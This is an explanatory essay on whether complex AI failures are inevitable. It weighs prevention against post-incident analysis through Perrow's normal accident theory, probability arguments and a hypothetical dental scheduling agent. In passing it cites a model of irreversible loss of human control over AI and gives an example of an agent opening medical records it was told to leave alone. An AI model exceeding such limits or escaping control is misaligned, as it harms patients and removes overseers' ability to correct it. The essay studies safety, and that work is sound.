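# Whether complex AI failures are inevitable: prevention and post-incident analysis compared

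## What counts as an AI failure, and what "inevitable" can mean

AI safety research, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, includes a dispute about accidents. Some theorists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, hold that systems with many closely linked parts will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. If that is true of AI, researchers may be putting too much effort into preventing failures and too little into finding out why they happened. Others answer that prevention makes failures much rarer, and that some failures would be too severe for anyone to learn from afterwards.

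Much of this dispute is about what "failure" and "inevitable" mean. "Failure" can refer to anything from a scheduling mistake to a catastrophe, and "inevitable" can express at least four claims, which need different evidence.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A dental practice might let an AI agent manage its appointment book. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, in this case an email account and a calendar. It reads patients' messages and moves or cancels appointments. The practice has two dentists called Shah. The agent is allowed to cancel any number of appointments without asking anyone.

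That arrangement is a hazard, meaning a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable. It may cause no harm for months. Then one Dr Shah falls ill, the receptionist tells the agent to clear Dr Shah's day, and the agent drafts cancellations for the wrong Dr Shah's patients. If the receptionist happens to notice and stops it, the practice has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If she is on the telephone, the messages go out and a patient with an infected tooth waits another week in pain. The event is then an incident, because an AI system caused or contributed to harm. An event is also an incident if an AI system breaks the limits that people set for it. If the agent had opened medical records it was told to leave alone, that would be an incident even if nobody was harmed.

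Prevention is work done before a failure to make it less likely or less severe. The practice might test the agent on ambiguous names before buying it, or require a person's approval for more than three cancellations at a time. The approval rule would limit the damage but would not make the agent better at telling two dentists apart. Post-incident analysis is the investigation of a failure or near miss to establish what happened, why, and what should change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) would call the agent's confusion of the two dentists a cognitive error, the cause closest to the harm. An investigator would then look for what in the system and its surroundings produced the confusion. The same framework works on hazards, so the practice can use it before a patient is harmed. Analysis can also lead to prevention, for example if the investigator recommends an approval rule and the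 practice adopts it.

People who collect records of AI incidents disagree about whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes this wording alongside the narrower definition from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits the OECD's use of "incident" to events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as hazards. So when the receptionist catches the wrong cancellations, that is an incident under the database's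 definition and a hazard under the OECD's.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" in the broader sense. It defines a hazard as a condition of the system that becomes dangerous when the system meets an outside situation. An incident may follow, which is either a near miss or a harm event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that most of those written for policy require realised harm, while others include harm that might have happened. Older industries tend to use the broader sense. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that American nuclear and transport authorities treat some harmless malfunctions as reportable.

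The choice matters for judging prevention. Suppose the practice's agent still drafts wrong cancellations, but under the approval rule a person now stops every one. A count that includes near misses would show no improvement, while a count of realised harm would show the problem gone, even though the agent makes as many errors as before. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) measures realised harm, using 1,901 incidents from three public collections.

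Sidhu and colleagues list a similar open problem, which is whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. When it is in doubt whether records describe the same incident, it keeps them separate, because failing to merge them would leave a duplicate, while merging them wrongly would erase an incident.

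### Four claims

The sentence "AI failures are inevitable" may express any of these:

- Some failure will occur eventually.
- A major accident will occur eventually.
- Prevention does not lower the rate at which failures occur.
- Effort should therefore move from prevention to investigation.

Writers easily slip from one sense of "inevitable" to another. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, summarises Perrow as arguing that complexity and tight links between parts make a major accident more probable over time, "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". This combines a forecast about accidents with a claim that precautions won't change it, and the forecast could be right even if the claim about precautions is wrong. The forecast also doesn't specify how often accidents will happen. A *Book Review* of Perrow, written for an Ohio University course, notes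 that the accidents he calls normal may be common or rare in a particular system.

Some writers on AI also move from predicting failures to recommending policy. Wei and Heim take Perrow's theory to imply that in complex AI systems "severe incidents are inevitable over time". Because of this and the limits of checks before release, they argue that work after release, such as incident reporting, becomes more important. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, reasoned instead that AI was spreading into critical technologies faster than safety research could follow, so more failures seemed inevitable and someone would have to establish their causes. Neither pair claims that prevention is useless, and their arguments support having investigators but not shifting effort from prevention to investigation.

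### How small chances add up

That some failure will occur is close to a truism for anything that people use often enough. Let *p* be the chance that one use fails, and suppose the uses are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. One use goes well with probability 1 − p. All of *n* uses go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

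1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the dental agent handles a million tasks a day across all the company's customers and fails at one task in a million. Over a year, that is 365 million tasks and an expected 365 failures, or about one a day. The chance of a whole year without a failure is practically zero.

If the company's engineers cut the failure rate a hundredfold, to one task in a hundred million, the expected number of failures drops to 3.65 a year. For a small p, (1 − p)^n is approximately e^(−np), so the chance of a year without failures is e^(−3.65), or 2.6%, and the chance of at least one failure is still about 97%. Further cuts to the failure rate eventually bring that chance down.

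| Chance that one task fails | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 365 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 36.5 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.65 | 97% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.365 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0365 | 3.6% |

The hundredfold improvement prevents about 361 failures a year, but it only changes the agent's failing at least once this year from certain to nearly certain. The near-certainty of some failure is therefore compatible with prevention that removes 99% of failures, and equally with prevention that removes none. The formula takes p as given, so people have to measure whether a safeguard lowers it.

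The arithmetic also doesn't show how often major accidents will happen. If, for illustration, one failure in a million is a disaster and the rest are nuisances, 365 failures a year would produce a disaster about every 2,700 years on average. If the ratio were one in a thousand, the average wait would be under three years, though the daily run of small failures would look the same.

The assumption that failures are independent is the weak point in applying this formula to AI, because every customer may be running a copy of the same model. Without independence, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the chance of at least one can change. If the 3.65 failures a year came in batches of a hundred, because a bad software update caused the same mistake in a hundred practices at once, there would be one batch about every 27 years. The chance of any failure in a given year would then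 be under 4%, rather than the 97% the formula gives. A database might record each batch as a hundred incidents or as one.

### When "eventually" fails

The claim that a major accident will occur eventually usually comes without a date. It rests on the idea that any yearly chance of an accident, however small, will produce one given enough time. *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, a 1985 essay by Hellman, illustrates the argument with Russian roulette. A player has one chance in six of dying at each pull of the trigger, so the chance of dying within n pulls is 1 − (5/6)^n. That is 66.5% within six pulls and 97.4% within twenty. Hellman argued that relying on nuclear deterrence amounts to pulling the trigger of a gun with many more chambers. In a later chapter, *Nuclear War*, he wrote that a lower chance per pull changes the time scale but leaves the outcome just as inevitable.

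For a chance that stays constant this is correct. But Hellman's 1985 essay goes further and holds that it makes no difference "whether the probability varies with time", and there the mathematics is against him. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that: 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. The chance of never having an accident is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

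and this product does not shrink to zero. It settles at about 0.81. There is some danger in every year for ever, and the odds are still better than four to one that the accident never comes. A rough check gives nearly the same answer, since the chance of ever having an accident cannot exceed the sum of the yearly chances, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … comes to 20%.

If the years are independent, an accident is certain to happen eventually if and only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit or some year's chance is 100%. Let q be the chance of an accident in a given year. The chance of escaping that year, 1 − q, is at most e^(−q), so the chance of escaping every year so far is at most e raised to minus the sum of the yearly chances. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of escape goes to zero. Now suppose the sum is finite and no year's chance is 100%. From some year onwards, the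 remaining chances add up to less than one half. The system has some chance of reaching that year without an accident, and if it does, it is more likely than not to avoid one for ever.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applied the same reasoning to anything that must last, from computer files to civilisations. In one of his examples, the yearly chance of losing data falls because the owner keeps adding backups. Each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one copy of the data, adds another drive each year, and replaces those that fail. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year, which becomes less likely as drives are added, and the chance that the data last for ever is about 29%. This result assumes that the drives fail independently. If there is also a constant yearly chance, however small, of a disaster that destroys every copy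 at once, eventual loss is certain again. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

Even when the rule makes an accident certain, calling it "inevitable" without giving a date may not be very informative, because it could happen next week or billions of years from now. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is 10% divided by the number of the year, so 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so an accident is certain eventually. But the chance of having had one within a century is only about 41%, and it would take more than a billion times the present age of the universe for that chance to reach 99%.

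Whether the yearly chance of an AI failure is rising or falling is a question of fact, and there are forces in both directions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models one extreme outcome, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, using a hazard rate: the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. (This statistical "hazard" is a rate, unlike the hazard of the practice having two Dr Shahs.) A rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), here about 11%. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds to the total. Safety research subtracts from it, and its findings continue to protect later models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of research removes. Without that measurement, nobody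 can show whether the total stays finite.

The years may not be independent either. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause an accident in 10% of years, and is otherwise perfectly safe. An observer who does not know whether the flaw exists would put the chance of an accident in any particular year at 5%. The sum of those yearly chances grows without limit, but there is still a 50% chance that the accident never happens, because the same unknown fact affects every year. The political scientist Joseph Nye raised a related objection about nuclear war in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (2022). He observed that people do not know what the interdependent probabilities are, though he thought the record since 1945 was reason to assume that the yearly figure is not among the higher ones.

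Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, concluded that Perrow's view cannot be disproved, partly because years without an accident don't rule out a later one. They think designers should learn the theory anyway. That seems fair as a warning, but no observation could show that "a major accident will occur eventually" is false, whereas a prediction that gave a rate and a period could be tested.

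### From forecast to effort

Hellman's essay treats disaster as certain on the current path, so it calls for the most thorough prevention imaginable, a world in which war is unthinkable. He did not propose better inquiries after the event because he expected nobody to be able to conduct them. The same forecast of certain failure can therefore support either prevention or post-incident analysis, depending on whether anyone would survive to study the failure.

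But if prevention did nothing to lower the rate of failure, investigation would lose most of its point too. An investigator at the dental practice reduces future harm only if somebody acts on the findings, by adding an approval rule or giving the two dentists distinct names in the calendar, and those acts are prevention. Investigators could still do the other work that Baggili and Behzadan describe, such as establishing who is liable and whether someone acted maliciously, but they could not make the next failure less likely. So anyone who wants more investigation for the sake of safety has to assume that prevention works, at least when it is based on investigators' findings.

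The remaining question is whether a little more work would achieve more in prevention or in post-incident analysis. A practice manager with one free afternoon could set up the approval rule or read last month's logs for mistaken cancellations that someone caught in time. Knowing that the agent will eventually make another mistake does not help her choose.

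## The argument that complex systems must have accidents

Perrow based his forecast on the structure of certain systems, not on adding up small chances. Parts and people fail in small ways all the time. In some systems these failures can combine in ways that nobody planned or can readily see, a property he called interactive complexity. If the system is also tightly coupled, with no slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Safeguards don't remove the danger, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the others. Better management doesn't remove it either, because an organisation can't fully combine the local freedom to improvise that complexity requires with the strict central control that tight coupling requires. A system with both properties will therefore have what Perrow called a normal accident, or system accident.

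Perrow did not mean that such accidents are frequent when he called them normal. In passages of his book that *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) reproduces, he compares them to death, which is normal for people even though each person dies only once.

### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In the 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow described the accident as a series of minor faults that together became serious.

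A leaking valve probably started the accident by letting water into the system that purifies the water for the steam generators. The normal water supply to the generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but two valves on their pipes were closed because someone had forgotten to reopen them after a routine test. Heat and pressure built up in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, because the light registered only the signal to close and not the valve's actual position. The operators therefore believed the valve was shut while cooling water escaped through it.

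Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. They feared it would fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut the emergency pumps back to about half. But the core was losing water, and no instrument measured the level there directly. The top of the core became uncovered and part of the fuel melted.

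Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators. Perrow replied that cutting back the pumps was an error only in hindsight. Some of the company's own experts and at least one expert at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressuriser.

But Perrow's article also contains the best evidence that the accident was foreseeable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at about 9% of its capacity, and the operators found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. The memo went from office to office for months. One engineer finally asked a manager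 about it at the water cooler, got an ambiguous answer and let the matter drop. The company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had separately described the same sequence in a report, which reached the regulator in November 1977 and the company in April 1978.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins concluded that the accident was not a normal one and that management failures explained it well enough. Perrow had already considered a version of this objection. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, which it could not reasonably analyse, and only the accident showed which warnings had mattered. Even the corrected instructions proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them some months later, and the company had to move back towards the old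 ones.

This is a good reason not to blame individuals, but it does not show that the accident was unpreventable. In the Davis-Besse memo, an investigator who understood the problem made a specific recommendation, but it did not prevent the next accident because nobody acted on it.

### Small failures and their combinations

The least controversial part of the argument is that small failures are constant. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and its staff told investigators they expected that one or two would sometimes be in the wrong position. Perrow noted that ammonia plants, a mature technology, averaged ten or eleven shutdowns a year and a fire every eleven months. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, a sociological study of why some accidents are unavoidable, John Downer (2010) adds that engineers could design a nearly perfect ten-million-dollar valve but couldn't design every component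 that way.

The number of possible combinations of parts grows much faster than the number of parts. Two thousand valves make about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three. Downer therefore argues that in a system with enough interacting parts, some billion-to-one coincidence is almost inevitable. If each group of three valves had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together in a given year, a plant with 2,000 valves would average about 1.3 such failures a year.

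Most of these combinations would do no harm, however. Perrow himself wrote that most things that go wrong do not matter, and that unplanned interactions are few even in complex systems. If one combination in a hundred were dangerous, the plant would have an accident about every 75 years. If one in ten thousand were dangerous, it would have one about every 7,500 years. So there are too many combinations for engineers to check them all, but how often accidents happen depends on how many combinations are dangerous, which designers can change.

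Perrow once forecast an accident rate. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years (years of operation summed over all reactors), or about one per 25 reactor-years. Evidence could contradict this forecast, although the result would depend on what counts as a near accident.

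A "complex" interaction is also harder to define than it first seems. One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi and happened to be gashed where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil leaked into the pump room, thinned in the heat, seeped around a shaft into the engine room and gave off vapour that exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine room. Nobody plans for a crane to drop its load on a boiler either, but Perrow does not count that interaction as complex, because the crane operator can see what is about to happen.

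Complexity in this sense depends partly on what people know. An interaction that is mysterious before an accident may be familiar afterwards, and an analyst may be tempted to call a system complex because its accident was surprising. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argued that Perrow's concepts are too ill-defined to show which accidents the theory covers. Perrow accepted that complexity can fall. He thought many production processes had probably begun as complex and tightly coupled, and that experience and better design had then removed some of the unexpected interactions.

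### Tight coupling and the chart

A system is tightly coupled if its processes cannot wait, its steps must happen in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Designers of such a system have to provide substitutes and buffers in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often find them when something goes wrong.

The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes. Those in other manufacturers' reactors, which were of a different type, took 15 or 30 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox's design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down. After the accident, the company had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, which made it less dependent on the relief valve. So designers can loosen coupling if they are willing to give up commercial advantages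 like this one.

Lack of time does not explain everything that happened there either. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and the operators could have stopped the leak at any point by closing another valve on the same line, but they did not understand what was wrong.

Perrow placed different kinds of system on a chart with interactions along one side and coupling along the other. These are some of his examples:

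| | Mostly linear interactions (expected or visible) | More complex interactions (unplanned and hard to see) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, mining |

A university's departments affect one another in unpredictable ways, but the collapse of one won't immediately bring down another. A dam's parts interact predictably, but there is little time to intervene once it starts to give way. Perrow's argument for inevitable accidents applies to systems that combine unpredictable interactions with fast-spreading failures, where operators don't have time to work out what is going wrong.

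Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement rather than measurement, and judgements can differ. He classed manufacturing as loosely coupled, while Downer gives the assembly line as an example of tight coupling, because a stoppage at one point halts the whole line. The chart's two dimensions, interactive complexity and coupling, aren't fully separate either. Perrow's 1981 article used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out in their critique *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tight coupling itself produces interactive complexity, because a change in one part quickly affects many others. The chart is useful for asking what could make a system dangerous, but it doesn't give accident rates.

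### Safeguards that cause accidents

Perrow had good examples of safety devices that did harm. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

In June 1980, American command posts received warnings of a Soviet missile attack. The warning system continually sent a test message to confirm that its lines were working, in the same format as a real warning but with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two and then apparently to other numbers. NORAD, the command responsible for the warnings, had no monitor showing what its equipment was sending. It later installed one and changed the format of the test message.

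Dulac and his co-authors accept that backups can add complexity, but they argue that Perrow treated backups as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit plugs that go only into the right socket. These measures often make the system simpler. Engineers don't have to predict every accident, since lifeboats help passengers no matter why the ship sinks.

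A safeguard that causes new accidents may still be worth having. If a plant would have ten accidents in a thousand years, and a backup prevents nine of them but causes one of its own, the plant has two accidents instead of ten. Safeguards would be futile only if they caused at least as many accidents as they prevented, and Perrow's examples don't establish that. Nor did Perrow hold that prevention leaves the failure rate unchanged. In 1981 he wrote that safety systems, good equipment and training "all help prevent accidents", while insisting that complexity would eventually defeat them.

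### Organisations with few accidents

Perrow's claim about management drew the most direct challenge. If an organisation can't be both centralised and decentralised, it should be hard to find one that runs a hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for such organisations, studying American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. With the psychologist Karl Weick, they developed the idea of a high-reliability organisation, which has far fewer accidents than the hazards of its work would suggest.

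On their account, leaders in these organisations give safety as much weight as performance. The organisations duplicate equipment and people, and on a carrier at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Crews learn from near misses and rehearse situations they haven't yet met. The organisations also seem to combine the two kinds of control. The Navy has a strict chain of command, but the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing.

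Dulac and colleagues object that the sailor can only call off a landing, which is usually the safe choice. The aircraft can go round again, and in peacetime it can often divert elsewhere. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for someone to correct a mistake. La Porte and a colleague reported that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. These systems are therefore neither especially complex nor tightly coupled, and Perrow's theory would have predicted their safety. Perrow had suggested in his book that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. If so, its safety record supports both his theory and the value of prevention.

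That answer does not cover Diablo Canyon, because a nuclear plant belongs to the category in which Perrow expected accidents. But a few good years at one plant are weak evidence against him. Two reactors running for seven years make 14 reactor-years. At Perrow's rate of one serious accident or near accident per 25 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−14/25), or about 57%, so the researchers would probably have found a clean record even if he was right.

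The definition of a high-reliability organisation is also problematic. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and his co-authors reply that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would meet this test, and that aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. Comparing accidents per landing or per flight would be more informative.

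The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since no accidental nuclear war had occurred, but Sagan found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm went off, and pilots who believed that war had begun prepared to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

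Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better than high-reliability theory did. He also found that the military learned less from near misses than high-reliability theory would predict, because secrecy kept reports from people who needed them and officers had reasons to hide mistakes.

Sagan's evidence can also support the other side. The pilots at Volk Field did not take off. When the faulty chip produced its second false alarm in 1980, officers established within three minutes that no attack was under way. Near misses show that something went wrong and also that something stopped it. To estimate the chance of war from them, he would have needed to know how likely the remaining safeguards were to hold, which he could not learn from the archives.

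### Cook on defences and root causes

Richard Cook came to a similar view from medicine in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a list of eighteen short points. He agrees with Perrow that complex systems always contain some failures, and that a catastrophe requires several together. But he gives more attention to why these systems usually work. They have many layers of defence, and doctors, pilots and other practitioners catch most of the problems that get through. Cook thinks these practitioners create safety from moment to moment by adapting to what they find.

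Cook only partly supports using Perrow's forecast to argue for more investigation. He says that failure-free operation requires experience with failure, but he also calls the search for a root cause "fundamentally wrong", since no single fault is enough to cause an accident. Investigators know the outcome, so they overestimate how obvious the danger was. The remedies they recommend usually add complexity and coupling, and guard against an accident that was very unlikely to recur in the same form.

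Cook's objection to root causes is convincing against an inquiry that stops at one culprit, but weaker against root-cause analysis that looks for several underlying conditions. On his own account, each contributing failure was necessary, so removing any one of them would have prevented that accident. Each failure an investigator finds is therefore a possible place to intervene.

Downer similarly says that the exact combination of events at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years. How reassuring that is depends on how detailed the description is. The full sequence of leaking valves and closed backups had never happened before. But at Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open, and operators had also cut back the cooling water because they misread the pressuriser. These similarities are enough for an investigator to see what should change.

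Cook offers almost no data for his eighteen points, which are generalisations from experience. Others would have to test his claim that remedies usually make a system more dangerous.

### Accidents caused by mistaken knowledge

Downer's own argument for unavoidable accidents requires neither complexity nor tight coupling. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about eighteen feet of its roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane with the passengers, many of whom were injured, still strapped into their seats.

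Boeing's engineers had planned for a tear in the fuselage. They divided the metal skin into ten-inch square panels with reinforcing straps between them. A crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, opening a small flap that would release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. The engineers tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin tore as they expected. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles they expected in the aircraft's lifetime, and found no major cracks.

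The engineers believed that tiny cracks around the rivets could not grow to 40 inches between inspections. In the nineteen-year-old Aloha aircraft, poor bonding had let salt water get between the sheets of metal. The resulting corrosion put stress on the rivets, and many small cracks formed along the same row. These cracks suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because engineers relied on an assumption that was reasonable at the time but false. Better testing can't eliminate such accidents, because every test leaves something out and engineers use their existing theories to decide what. Boeing's engineers thought the number of pressure cycles mattered most, so they tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. To find the problem, they would have had to suspect beforehand that age, salt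 and bad glue mattered together.

This particular accident, however, may have been preventable. The federal investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance programme, although the airline said it had followed the rules. Aviation engineers already knew that some early 737s had flaws that caused cracking, but they did not know how quickly small cracks could join. Downer's general point still holds, because engineers can never be certain that all their assumptions are true.

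Epistemic accidents are more likely in new kinds of technology, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories. This is one reason the argument matters for AI. They are also more likely to recur than Perrow's accidents, because the same mistaken assumption affects every copy of a design. In 1954 metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. Investigators couldn't recover enough of the wreck from the sea to find the cause, and a second Comet failed in the same way within months. After the Aloha accident, by contrast, engineers learned what had happened and changed how they maintained ageing aircraft. In 2010 Downer wrote that there had never been another incident like it.

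The value of an investigation therefore depends partly on the kind of accident. Downer thinks that engineers have little to learn from a normal accident, since everyone already knows that valves stick, but a great deal from an epistemic one. The Davis-Besse incident suggests that he undervalues normal accidents, because its investigator learned how operators would respond to a stuck valve, even though he learned nothing new about valves.

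A system's yearly chance of an accident can keep falling even while hidden errors remain, if its design changes slowly and every accident corrects a false belief. Downer credits much of aviation's safety to this combination of cautious design and learning from past crashes. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, Downer wrote in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that it was an anomaly for such a simple and preventable error to endanger a flight. The rarity of such cases suggests that prevention had been working well.

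### How many accidents the theory covers

Hopkins's other main complaint is that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents, and Perrow would have agreed that the number is small. According to Downer, Perrow counted Three Mile Island as a normal accident, but not the 1984 Bhopal chemical leak, the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that same year. In Perrow's terms, most accidents are component failures, in which one fault leads to others by predictable steps.

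Admirers have often given Perrow more credit than this. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a notice of the book's second edition, presented Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* as perfect confirmation of his warnings. These disasters show that complicated organisations can fail disastrously, but if they were not system accidents, they can't be evidence that system accidents are inevitable. On Perrow's own classification, better engineering and management could in principle have prevented them.

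Downer sees the narrow scope of Perrow's theory as a strength because it makes the theory compatible with research on preventing other accidents. Sagan had treated the two schools as rivals, but Perrow can be right that some accidents are unavoidable while La Porte and his colleagues are right that good organisations avoid many others. The narrower version of the theory is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to expect that prevention will fail in general.

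### What Perrow recommended

Perrow concluded that some technologies should be abandoned or restricted, not that people should accept accidents and concentrate on investigating them. In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, he sorted technologies by how much harm they could do and how costly it would be to replace them. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because a single accident could be catastrophic and he thought there were better alternatives. He would have restricted shipping and research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. He thought chemical plants, aircraft, mining and several other technologies could continue, with improvements requiring only modest effort.

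Charles Perrow put chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear plants in the same cell of his chart, so he expected all three to have system accidents. Of the three, he recommended abandoning only nuclear power, because he also considered how bad the worst accident would be and what people could use instead.

Perrow did value the study of near misses. In his book, he praises the Air Safety Reporting System, set up in 1975, through which American pilots and controllers could report dangerous events with immunity from punishment in all but extreme cases. The system was receiving more than 4,000 reports a year. He wanted similar systems for shipping and nuclear power, even though he would have preferred to close the nuclear plants.

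## Whether AI systems meet the conditions for such accidents

Perrow's theory predicts system accidents only where interactive complexity and tight coupling occur together. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are tightly coupled. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications have both properties and may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classified AI on Perrow's chart as complex but "not tightly coupled", because few systems connected one model to another. They expected people to join models together more closely, and thought a normal accident would eventually happen.

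Part of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of AI systems. A chatbot that answers a question and a group of agents that can spend money may run on the same model but belong in different parts of the chart.

### Interactive complexity

Engineers had this kind of trouble with self-adjusting machines long before language models. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes "bursting", a fault of the adaptive controllers that industry began using in the 1970s and 1980s. Such a controller keeps revising its estimates of how the plant behaves. While the plant runs steadily, its signals carry too little information to keep those estimates accurate, and they drift until the plant begins to swing back and forth. The swings supply the missing information, the controller corrects its estimates, and the plant settles down. An operator sees a long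 period of normal running, then a disturbance with no visible cause. Designers could not predict bursting because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant.

Neural networks are even harder to follow, because they learn their behaviour from data and engineers cannot tell by inspecting a network how it will respond to a new input. Bianchi and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That count is little evidence of risk by itself, because the risk depends, as with the valves at Three Mile Island, on how many of the possible interactions are dangerous.

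Their account of machine translation is more convincing. Older programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling parts of speech and then looking up words, and engineers could check the result of each step. A modern network does the whole job at once, so engineers have no intermediate results to check. In 2017 Facebook's software translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", and the mistake led to an innocent man's arrest.

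Complexity in Perrow's sense grows further when people connect models to tools and to one another. Suppose the dental practice adds two more agents, one that orders supplies according to how full the calendar is and one that bills patients who miss appointments. The scheduling agent moves a day's patients to another branch by deleting their appointments and entering new ones there. The ordering agent then finds an empty day and cancels the anaesthetic, while the billing agent finds patients who never arrived and charges them. Every agent has followed its instructions, and testing each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

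Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good results for each component of an AI system are necessary but don't establish that the whole system is safe. Williams and Yampolskiy mention a mild real case in which Wikipedia bots made conflicting edits to articles because each made the edits its own creator wanted.

However, the evidence that AI has already had system accidents is thin. Bianchi and colleagues cite a smart speaker that offered pornography to a child instead of a song, and an automated grading system that disadvantaged some British students. In Perrow's terms these look like component failures, since in each case one part went wrong and caused harm in an obvious way. Bianchi and colleagues also cite Chernobyl, which Perrow did not count as a normal accident.

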